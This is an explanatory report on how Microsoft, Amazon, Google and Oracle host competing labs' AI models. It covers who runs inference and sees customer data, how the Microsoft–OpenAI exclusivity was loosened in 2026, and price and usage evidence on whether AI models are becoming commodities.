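# Cloud companies that host rival AI models: competition on compute and responsibility for safety

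## What does a cloud company do when it hosts another firm's AI model?

A cloud company owns data centers and rents out the computers in them. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle do this at the largest scale and are known as hyperscalers. All four also sell access to AI models, many of which come from other firms, including direct competitors. A bank that keeps its records with Amazon can use a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek through the same account and pay for it on the same bill.

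A lab is a company that trains AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are labs, and Google is both a lab and a hyperscaler. A cloud company is a host when it offers customers a model, whoever trained it, and its model catalog is the list of models available through one account. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both need compute, meaning chips, data centers and power. A frontier model is among the most generally capable of its time, and labs usually guard its weights closely. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Customers' software reaches a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and customers usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

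Momentic, a software-testing company, buys Anthropic's Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's catalog. Momentic's customers describe a test in plain English, and Claude Opus works through the product's screens to carry it out. In a testimonial in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Momentic puts its traffic at millions of tokens per minute. Claude in Foundry can run on Nvidia's GB300 chips in the data centers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The supply chain in this example goes from chip maker to data center to host to lab to application builder to user. The user may not know which lab's model reads the test or whose data center it runs in.

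### What the four catalogs hold

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers its catalog of models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists roughly 140 entries from 19 developers, including 19 entries from Anthropic and 16 from OpenAI, among them GPT-6 Astra. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, five Chinese developers and Amazon itself are also listed. Google's only entries are its open-weight Gemma models, not its flagship Gemini. Ruba Borno, who heads AWS's sales through partner firms, gave a looser figure of "over a hundred models" in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026). Any such count is imprecise because sixteen of the entries are image tools from one company, Stability AI, and several of those do a single job, such as removing a background.

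Microsoft gives the size of its catalog as "more than 1,900 models" in its documentation, but its live listing, *All AI models*, showed 11,251 in May 2026. Most come from outside partners and community contributors, and they include hundreds of open models from the public library Hugging Face. For questions of responsibility, the total matters less than whether Microsoft sells a model itself. According to the list it published in May, Microsoft sells all the OpenAI models on Azure and selected models from Cohere, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI. It supports these models and describes their evaluation as rigorous. The rest, including Claude, are partner and community models, which their own providers typically validate.

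In 2026, Google renamed its catalog from Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a change that Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) calls a significant rebranding. Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* advertises more than 200 models, including Google's own and open ones. Google Cloud lists only 27 partner models that it runs as a managed service: fifteen versions of Claude, six of xAI's Grok, four models from Mistral and two from AI21 Labs. The list includes no OpenAI models.

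Oracle has the smallest selection. Its *OCI Enterprise AI Features* lists five suppliers (Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), but not Anthropic. An unofficial tally from May, the *OCI GenAI Catalog*, counted 27 active chat models. That month, Oracle's *Generative AI Models by Region* listed only two OpenAI models, both open-weight. It also listed Google's Gemini, which Amazon does not sell.

The catalogs still overlap considerably. Grok is in all four and Claude in three, and the exclusive deal that once kept OpenAI's best models on Azure has ended. The catalogs often differ in who operates the model.

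### The host runs the model

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on a Bedrock model. The assistant sends a prompt to Bedrock with the insurer's AWS credentials. Bedrock checks that the insurer has permission to use the model, then passes the prompt to a copy running inside AWS. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each lab's models, which the lab cannot access, and the traffic never leaves the AWS network. The answer returns by the same route, without involving the lab that trained the model.

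AWS runs automated abuse detection on customers' prompts and the model's answers, and in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it reserves a right to store or review content in limited circumstances. The lab that developed the model normally sees none of this content. Since June 2026, however, a few models, including Claude Fable 5, have been available only to customers who agree to let AWS share their prompts and answers with the lab.

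Microsoft handles OpenAI's models on Azure in much the same way. It promises customers that their prompts are not available to OpenAI and that the Azure copies do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft monitors use of the models itself, with filters that check prompts and answers as they pass through. When its software detects signs of abuse, it may pull a sample of the traffic for review, first by another AI model and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those employees must be located there. If a customer's traffic is flagged repeatedly, Microsoft can slow the service or suspend the account.

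Microsoft can therefore stop a request, and so can the customer's administrators, who decide which staff and programs may call which model. OpenAI cannot see the traffic or control the machines, so it would presumably have to go through Microsoft to cut off a particular user, though Microsoft describes no procedure for this.

Running a model and selling it are separate roles. Microsoft says partner labs such as Cohere set the license terms and price of their models in Foundry, even where Microsoft operates the machines and processes the prompts.

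### The lab runs the model and the host supplies the storefront

Claude in Foundry works differently, and the details changed during 2026. In April, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum what data Anthropic kept (Meyer, 2026, *Clarification Need*). A Microsoft moderator replied that Anthropic ran the models on its own infrastructure. Microsoft handled identity checks, billing and API management. The moderator could not point to a published retention period and warned against assuming that Anthropic kept nothing.

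Since June, Microsoft Foundry has offered two versions of Claude hosting. Models "Hosted on Azure" run in Microsoft's data centers, while those "Hosted on Anthropic" run on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates the service in both cases, so the arrangement still holds in December 2026, and only the location of the machines has changed for some models. Seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry have the Azure option. The most capable Claude models, in the Fable and Mythos lines, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

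To use Claude this way, the insurer's administrator picks a model in Foundry, accepts Microsoft's marketplace terms and creates a deployment. The claims assistant then sends its prompt to an Azure address with an Azure key or identity token. Azure checks the credential and passes the request to the service that Anthropic operates. Claude produces an answer, and Anthropic's safety systems may flag the exchange. The answer returns through Azure with two tracking numbers, which let support staff trace a fault across both companies' systems. Microsoft meters the usage hourly and adds it to the insurer's monthly Azure bill.

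In this arrangement Anthropic is the "data processor", the company that handles the prompts. With the Azure option, the content it retains stays on Azure infrastructure, including flagged content awaiting Anthropic's review. Anthropic's own systems receive usage and billing records, along with scores from its safety classifiers (smaller automated systems that flag or block dangerous requests and answers). InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that flagged customer data could leave Azure even under the Azure option. Anthropic's current guide contradicts that report on where prompts and answers are stored.

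Anthropic can stop a request because it runs the inference. It also decides in which countries Microsoft may offer the models, and in May Anthropic alone decided who could access Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Microsoft still controls access through its storefront, because requests go through only with a valid Azure identity and subscription.

Some buyers care about this difference. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because processing isn't guaranteed to stay in Europe. An engineer in the same article finds OpenAI's models "much easier to get approved" in German companies because Microsoft runs them itself. Anthropic still offers only global or US processing in Foundry, so the bank's objection still applies.

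Oracle has a similar arrangement with xAI. According to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (New)*, the Grok models run in an Oracle data center, but xAI manages them in a section of the cloud set aside for it. Oracle's *Generative AI Service FAQ* says they run with zero data retention, so no one stores prompts or answers after the reply. For Cohere's and Meta's models in the same catalog, Oracle promises to share no data with the labs.

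Which company runs a model therefore depends on the cloud selling it as much as on the model itself. Microsoft hosts the Grok models it sells, but xAI manages them on Oracle's cloud. AWS runs Claude Opus 5.5 on Bedrock, while Anthropic runs the same model in Microsoft Foundry. A customer who wants to know which company can read a prompt has to ask about the specific catalog they use.

### The customer runs open weights alone

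A customer can use an open-weight model without an operator. In Microsoft's version, called "managed compute," the customer chooses a model from the catalog, Azure loads the weights onto virtual machines reserved for that customer, and Microsoft charges by the hour of machine time instead of by the token. Oracle similarly lets customers import open models into its cloud. A customer can also rent bare machines from a hyperscaler or a neocloud (a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips) and install everything itself.

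The insurer's prompt now goes to an endpoint that the insurer controls. The lab that trained the model sees none of this traffic and may not know that the insurer exists. The host supplies and bills for the machines, but by default it does not assign reviewers like those Microsoft assigns to OpenAI's models. Microsoft sells an optional content filter that customers can connect to managed compute, but they have to set it up and pay for it separately.

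The lab cannot recall weights that someone has already downloaded. The host can close the customer's account and shut down the machines, but that stops everything the customer runs there, and the customer can load the same weights elsewhere. The customer controls what the model answers from day to day.

### Why buyers go through a catalog

Many companies prefer to buy a model through a cloud provider's catalog rather than directly from the lab, for reasons that have little to do with the model. Microsoft argues that most corporate AI projects stall on procurement, governance, networking and data rather than model quality. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it sells products that address those problems, but the buyers InfoQ quotes have similar concerns.

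One reason customers use a cloud company's catalog is that it simplifies purchasing. Large companies usually require a new supplier to pass legal, security and purchasing reviews, but a catalog lets them add a lab's model under a cloud account they have already approved, though they may still have to accept the lab's terms. A second reason is that administrators can control access to the model with the same roles and network rules they use for their other cloud services. On Google's platform, for instance, an administrator must grant a purchasing role before anyone can enable a partner model.

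Large customers also often agree to buy a set amount of cloud services over several years, typically in return for a discount, and they generally owe the full sum whether or not they use the services. Eligible Microsoft customers can count spending on Claude in Foundry toward their Azure Consumption Commitment. To a department with an unspent commitment, Claude through Azure can feel almost free, whereas buying the same tokens from Anthropic would require a new budget. InfoQ calls this "the practical unlock", and it gives the host an advantage over the lab's direct sales even when the price per token is the same.

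Privacy used to be another reason to use a cloud company's catalog. The security analysts at Securosis write that regulated firms and European organizations chose Bedrock because the labs never saw their data. Without that guarantee, in their view, Bedrock is "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Other catalogs also have fewer features. For example, Claude in Foundry lacks batch processing, and the Azure-hosted version cannot execute code. InfoQ also found customers who had to request capacity through a form, with no assurance of approval. Companies accept these limits, which suggests that the contract and the committed budget are important to them.

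The host may also come to choose which model a customer uses. Foundry, which Berry (2026) calls Microsoft's "supply chain for enterprise AI" in *Foundry Models*, includes a router, an AI model that picks a model for each prompt. Berry expects that with better routing, users may not need to choose a model at all. A customer could then use several labs' models without having selected any of them.

### The safety decisions along the chain

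When one company trains a model and serves it to the public, it makes every decision about safety itself, apart from those that courts and regulators make. Hosting spreads the same decisions over several companies:

- Training: what the model learns, including which requests it learns to refuse. This falls to the lab, though customers can retrain some models afterwards.
- Testing: who looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release, and what result would delay it.
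- Listing: whether a host adds the model to its catalog, and which customers may use it.
- Filtering: which prompts and answers an automated system blocks as they pass, and whether the customer can switch that system off.
- Monitoring: who examines traffic over time for signs of misuse, and how much of it they may keep in order to do so.
- Withdrawal: who can remove a model or cut off a customer, and how quickly.
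- Compensation for harm: who pays when a model's output injures someone. AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for what they put in and for what comes out, which a court may or may not accept.

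## How did rival models come to be sold on the same clouds?

Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company that sold OpenAI's leading models. Amazon sold Claude and many other models but could not sell the ones behind ChatGPT because of contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI, which the two companies loosened in stages.

### Microsoft's exclusive rights

In September 2020, Microsoft licensed GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, for use in its own products and services (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft (2020) described the license as exclusive, but OpenAI still sold other developers access to the model through its API (OpenAI, 2020).

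In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft and OpenAI extended their arrangement. Microsoft (2023) said that Azure, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, would run all of the lab's research, products and API traffic. Customers could buy a model from OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, but both ran in Microsoft's data centers. No other cloud company could resell the API. In January 2025, Microsoft confirmed that this exclusivity remained in place under a contract running through 2030, but it relaxed its claim on OpenAI's new computing capacity, keeping only a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025).

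The exclusivity rule led some Amazon cloud customers to turn to Microsoft. In April 2023, AWS named Grammarly among the AI startups that ran on its cloud. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's models are now available everywhere*, the company, now called Superhuman, later turned to Microsoft for AI services because only Azure had OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that Amazon lost cloud business to Microsoft for three years for the same reason.

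### Catalogs with several suppliers

Amazon responded by selling models from several labs. AWS announced Bedrock in April 2023 as a limited preview, with models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Stability AI alongside Amazon's own Titan line. One of the first customers was Coda, which makes software for shared documents. Its chief executive said Coda could add generative AI quickly because all its data was already on AWS. By November, Amazon had added models from Cohere and Meta (Amazon, 2023).

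Oracle agreed to sell models from two large labs in the summer of 2025. On June 17, Oracle (2025) announced that it would offer xAI's Grok models, and xAI said it would also use Oracle's cloud to train and run its next ones. On August 14, Oracle and Google announced that Oracle would sell Google's flagship model, Gemini, starting with version 2.5, although the two companies compete for cloud customers.

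Microsoft's exclusive deal restricted where OpenAI could sell but left Microsoft free to buy from OpenAI's rivals. On September 24, 2025, Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software (Microsoft, 2025). Claude was first available in a research agent and a tool for building custom agents. A customer's administrator had to switch it on because Claude ran outside Microsoft's systems and under Anthropic's terms of service.

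Claude became available on Foundry through a partnership announced on November 18, 2025, in which Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic. Microsoft committed to keeping Claude in its Copilot products, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Anthropic could now advertise Claude as the only frontier model on all three of the most prominent clouds. OpenAI's contract still prevented it from offering its models on all three.

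### The October 2025 terms and the dispute over Amazon

Three weeks before the Claude deal, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, its API would stay exclusive to Azure until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

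Under the agreement, OpenAI could also provide its API to US national security customers on any cloud and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. It could develop products jointly with other companies, but any API products that resulted had to stay on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud.

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies announced a joint "stateful runtime environment" for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. With an ordinary API, a developer sends separate requests and must include in each one whatever the model needs to know from earlier ones. The new service, which would run on AWS, would keep an agent's memory, tools and permissions in place between steps.

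Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their partnership was unchanged. But The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* recounts a March report in The Information that Microsoft executives thought the product might violate their exclusivity. According to the Financial Times, Microsoft had considered legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. Judging by the October terms, the companies seem to have disagreed over whether an agent service that calls OpenAI's models at every step counts as an API product, which could plausibly be argued either way.

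### What changed in April 2026

The companies settled the matter on April 27, 2026, by amending the agreement. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list of terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds that may sell OpenAI's API | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
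| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models, and its license to them is no longer exclusive. The license still lets Microsoft sell the models and build them into Copilot until 2032, whatever deals OpenAI makes with other cloud companies. Microsoft also remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and a major shareholder.

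OpenAI must still release its products on Azure before other clouds, unless a product needs capabilities that Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support". The Next Web paraphrases this as "cannot or chooses not to", which would make the exception easier to meet. The companies did not say how long Azure's head start lasts, and its value depends heavily on whether that is a day or several months.

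Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from OpenAI's models, and Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* describes OpenAI as giving up this income in exchange for the freedom to sell elsewhere. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to The Next Web, even when the models run on a competitor's cloud. If OpenAI earned $100 million from customers on AWS, for example, Microsoft would receive $20 million. The total payments are capped, but the published terms do not give the size of the cap.

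Microsoft also gained certainty, because OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 regardless of the company's technical progress. Under the earlier arrangement, they could have ended early if the panel had verified AGI. OpenAI gained a limit on the total it will owe, and it can now license its technology to others.

### OpenAI's models reach the other clouds

AWS began offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock the next day, April 28, starting with a limited preview of GPT-5.4. AWS chief executive Matt Garman promised GPT-5.5 within weeks. The launch also included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the disputed runtime, renamed Bedrock Managed Agents. Each agent in that service has its own identity and keeps a log of its actions, and Bedrock handles all the inference. AWS has since added newer models.

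Oracle followed on June 10, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle customers would soon be able to spend their existing cloud credits on OpenAI's frontier models and Codex. The announcement is mainly about purchasing, and the credits work much as Azure commitments do for Claude.

Google took longer. Axios reported in April that Google was studying how it might work with OpenAI under the revised terms, and on October 21 OpenAI confirmed that its frontier models and Codex were coming to Google Cloud. Google already offered two of OpenAI's open-weight models, which Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* lists as gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B. The new agreement covers OpenAI's closed models.

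The first release on Google Cloud includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that only invited customers can use the models, for development and internal testing. These customers may not use them to run a live product. Pogorelec's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google still has to add a zero data retention option. The companies planned general availability "in the coming weeks", but as of early December neither appears to have announced it.

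### Why each side agreed

OpenAI wanted to reach the many large companies that keep their data and applications on AWS or Google Cloud. To use OpenAI's models through Azure, those companies had to bring in a second cloud provider. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said in April that business customers wanted the models in an environment they already knew and trusted.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. The day Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several internal targets for revenue and users, while Anthropic was gaining ground in coding and business sales. OpenAI disputed the negative picture and said it was "firing on all cylinders". Claude's availability on all three big clouds may have contributed to Anthropic's gains, though its strength at coding could explain much of them.

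Amazon benefits because a customer who can get OpenAI's models on Bedrock has one less reason to move data and spending to Azure. Garman said customers had asked for the models "for a really long time". Fried (2026) points out in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published a figure for how much business the models have brought.

Google's decision is more surprising, since every customer who picks GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud might have picked Gemini. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that he doesn't think the deal necessarily hurts Gemini. Customers still pay Google for its cloud platform, data services and security, whichever model they use. That gives Google Cloud a good reason to accept the deal, but Gemini could still lose sales.

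Spending on OpenAI's models counts toward a customer's existing commitment to Google Cloud. It also qualifies for Google's Flexible Savings Plans, which lower token prices across several labs' models in return for a monthly spending commitment. A customer on such a plan can switch from Gemini to GPT-6 Astra and keep the discount, but would lose it by moving to AWS.

Microsoft had the most to lose, because exclusive access to OpenAI had been Azure's clearest advantage over AWS. The amendment spared it a possible court fight with OpenAI, and the revenue share gives it a financial interest in OpenAI's sales on other clouds. Microsoft also depended less on OpenAI than it had in 2023, since by the time of the amendment it was selling Claude and had begun releasing its own models. The Next Web takes this as a sign that Microsoft expects OpenAI to become one supplier among many.

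Buyers wanted to choose a model without moving their data or negotiating another contract. Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, plans to offer its customers OpenAI's models through Google Cloud so that they also get Google's security and compliance features. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, says in *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026) that customers should be able to pick the right model for each job. A customer might use a cheap, fast model to sort incoming complaints and a more capable one to investigate the difficult ones.

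### What is still sold on one cloud only

Gemini is sold on two of the four clouds, Google's and Oracle's. In July 2026, Oracle (2026) announced plans to extend it to Oracle's own business applications, Fusion and NetSuite. In October, Morange called Google the only hyperscaler offering all three leading closed models (*What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*). Amazon and Microsoft both sell OpenAI's models and Claude, but not Gemini.

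Google may see less risk in selling Gemini through Oracle than through AWS or Azure, because Oracle is a much smaller cloud competitor. Selling Gemini on AWS or Azure would give their customers one less reason to come to Google. Claude, by contrast, is sold on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud but not on Oracle. Google Cloud now lets customers choose between a version of Claude that Google runs and one that Anthropic runs.

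Every leading lab's main models are therefore available on more than one cloud, if OpenAI's preview on Google counts. The models that Amazon and Microsoft make themselves are more likely to be limited to one cloud. Neither company's models are among the partner models that Google runs as a managed service, and neither company is one of Oracle's five model suppliers.

Some products built around models also remain under exclusive terms. Under OpenAI's February deal with Amazon, AWS was to be the only outside cloud company distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, according to the trade site Marketing Edge. In the April amendment, Microsoft allows OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud, but the amendment does not mention OpenAI's promise to Amazon.

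## Are AI models becoming commodities?

Buyers of a commodity, such as wheat or crude oil, see every seller's product as much the same and choose mainly on price. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in March 2025 that "the models are getting commoditized" and that the real value lay in products and the systems around them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a related forecast in October 2026. Data on prices and usage support the idea for open-weight models and for simple tasks such as translation, but mostly count against it for frontier models, where many buyers have kept paying much higher prices.

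### What Nadella and Jassy have claimed

Nadella explained his argument at length in late 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* why the labs would not end up with all the profit. Nadella replied that a lab may have a "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize. He argued that after a lab has done the expensive work of innovation, it is "one copy away from that being commoditized". A company that already holds the customers' data and the software around the model could take a capable open-weight model, train it further on that data and keep the profit.

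But he added that "the argument can be made both ways". He said that if one model were far better than all the others, its maker would take the whole market.

By 2026, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sounded more worried about the labs' power. In a post that Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt warning on AI and the tech ecosystem* dates to June 14, he warned against companies "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". In this scenario, customers' own knowledge becomes the commodity. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* contrasts the post with his March 2025 remark and suggests that commoditization may be moving more slowly than he had hoped. He advised companies to build a "learning loop", meaning their own tests, data and training systems, so that they could replace the underlying model without losing what they had learned.

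Nadella followed this with two more posts in July. The first, which PPC Land dates to July 12, reverses the economist Kenneth Arrow's puzzle that a seller of information cannot show it to a buyer without giving it away. Nadella argued that with AI, the buyer has to give away knowledge to get good results. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other executives and investors voiced similar concerns around the same time.

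In the second post, on July 23, Nadella recommended "using the right model for each task". According to ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*, he said Microsoft's in-house models were beating frontier models in many uses with far fewer tokens. The only results he gave came from Microsoft's own testing. His advice is hard to reconcile with the commodity claim, because matching models to tasks has little point if the models are interchangeable.

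Jassy made his forecast on Amazon's earnings call of October 29, 2026. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that six to eight models could become capable of handling at least 95 percent of workloads within two to three years. The paraphrase doesn't make clear whether each model could handle that share alone or only the group together. If each could, customers would have several substitutes for almost any job. But Jassy also expected different models to stand out in reasoning, coding, visual tasks, speed and cost, and most customers to use more than one. That sounds more like a handful of specialized suppliers than a commodity market.

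Both men run companies that sell many labs' models and would lose influence if one lab pulled far ahead. Jassy told investors that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, Amazon's core service for renting computers. As ProMarket points out, Microsoft sells the tools for Nadella's learning loop through Azure and bills for them by use, whichever model a customer picks. But Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, a stake then valued at about $135 billion. Interchangeable models would presumably reduce the value of that stake, so Nadella also has a reason to want models to remain different.

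To call AI models commodities is to make three claims: that the price of a given ability falls, that customers can easily switch between labs, and that labs cannot earn a lasting margin. Some of these can be true without the others. For example, the price of a given amount of computing power fell for decades, while Intel earned high margins on its processors for much of that time.

### The price of a given ability has collapsed

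The most detailed evidence on prices comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws on prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface, and adds company-level records from Azure. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and Fradkin is affiliated with Amazon as well as Boston University.

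One analysis compared models using an index that combines scores on eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills, and tracked the price of the cheapest model within each band of scores. By this measure, the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 per million tokens of input, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). A thousandfold fall would bring that price to three cents.

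Test scores measure ability imperfectly. A model can do well on a test because its training data contained similar questions, so a cheap model that matches GPT-4 on tests may still do worse in daily work. But even if the true fall in price were only a tenth as large, it would still be a hundredfold in two years. Computing costs took about a decade to fall that far under Moore's Law, the trend of chips doubling their transistor count roughly every two years.

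Three of the authors published a journal version in the summer of 2026, using OpenRouter data. Its abstract, which Taylor (2026) reprints, again reports the thousandfold fall. The newsletter writer asator quotes the article's explanation in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Labs have learned to get the same ability from smaller models, which need less computation per request. Hosts have better chips and software for running them. Competition then passes the savings on to customers.

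Customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. In 2025, the average price OpenRouter users paid stayed at around $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over that year, the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the index. Total bills can therefore rise while prices fall. Uber's technology chief said in April 2026 that the company had spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026).

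Labs that keep their weights closed rarely cut the price of a model after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks and open ones in 10.5 percent. New versions often launch at the old price; Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers who want to pay less for the same ability therefore have to switch to a different model, often one from another lab.

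Du argues that prices at the top of the market follow no steady downward trend. Using 60 prices from 2020 to 2026, Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but finds no clear pattern for flagships. The flagship result is weak for several reasons:

- It rests on only 12 prices.
- Du defines flagships as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model leaves the tier once its price falls far enough.
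- Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship but then uses the fall from GPT-4's $30 to GPT-4.1's $2 to illustrate the middle tier.

Labs can still launch expensive models. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o. But Du's tiers can't show whether prices at the top are staying high over time.

### Cheap open models carry a minority of the traffic

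Open-weight models cost much less than closed ones with similar test scores. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models, controlling for test scores, how much text a model can take in and whether it can reason in steps before answering. They found that open models were 85 to 91 percent cheaper, depending on what else they controlled for, and rounded the figure to 90 percent.

Models that match their rivals' scores at a tenth of the price haven't won most of the business, which suggests that buyers don't treat models with equal scores as equal products. On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as xAI's closed coding model became popular. (The paper's introduction puts the open share "consistently below 30%", which doesn't fit the August figure.) *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion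 tokens by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar figure of about a third in late 2025.

Open models' share of spending must be much smaller than their share of tokens. If they accounted for 30 percent of tokens, at a tenth of the price per token of closed models, they would receive about 4 percent of spending.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why buyers pay so much more for closed models. The tests may miss real differences in quality, or buyers may value open models less because of concerns about privacy, reputation or customer support. Either explanation would mean that buyers see the products as different, but only a difference in quality would protect the labs for long, because a cloud company can itself provide support and privacy terms for an open model.

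Aubakirova and colleagues also compared what users paid for each model with how much they used it. The prices below include discounts for reused text, and the last column is calculated from the study's usage figures.

| Model | Type | Average price per million tokens | Usage compared with DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | $1.96 | 2.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | $1.94 | 1.9 times |
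| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | $0.15 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | Open | $0.39 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Closed | $34.97 | Less than a thousandth |
| Qwen 2 7B | Open | $0.05 | Less than a thousandth |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost five times as much as DeepSeek V3 but was used twice as much, while one of the cheapest models had almost no usage. Across all models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. That figure probably understates how much buyers care about price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the market "has not yet commoditized". OpenRouter has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it charges a fee for connecting customers to many different models.

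Hosts of the same open model offer a cleaner test because they run identical weights. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 14 open models each had at least ten hosts. Demirer and colleagues found large price differences for the same model, whereas in a pure commodity market a host that charged more than its rivals would lose nearly all its customers. They estimated a price elasticity of about −1.1, meaning that a 1 percent price cut brought a host about 1.1 percent more traffic. A 10 percent cut would raise its revenue by only about 1 percent.

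Some of these customers were probably paying for speed, since faster hosts tended to charge more. The estimate also includes choices that OpenRouter's software made for customers. Because it covers only open models, it doesn't measure how many customers would leave Claude for GPT-6 if Anthropic raised its prices.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that its OpenRouter data cover just under 1 percent of all inference. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups, and nearly half of recent usage is programming. They chose a service built for changing models, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or an insurer does. The data also leave out companies that run open weights on machines they rent themselves, so the true share of open models could be higher.

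### Customers change models often but don't always change labs

Developers on the OpenRouter marketplace move to new models quickly. The ten leading models in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point that year.

Some of this movement is between models from the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Customers who upgrade from one Claude model to the next aren't treating the labs as interchangeable.

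Other launches brought in new usage. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by subsidized prices and coding apps that offered it for free. Usage of other leading models kept growing or shrinking much as before. This does not fit well with a market where labs mainly take customers from each other by undercutting on price.

The share of companies on Azure using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those using several still sent over 90 percent of their traffic to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than companies routinely using different models for different jobs.

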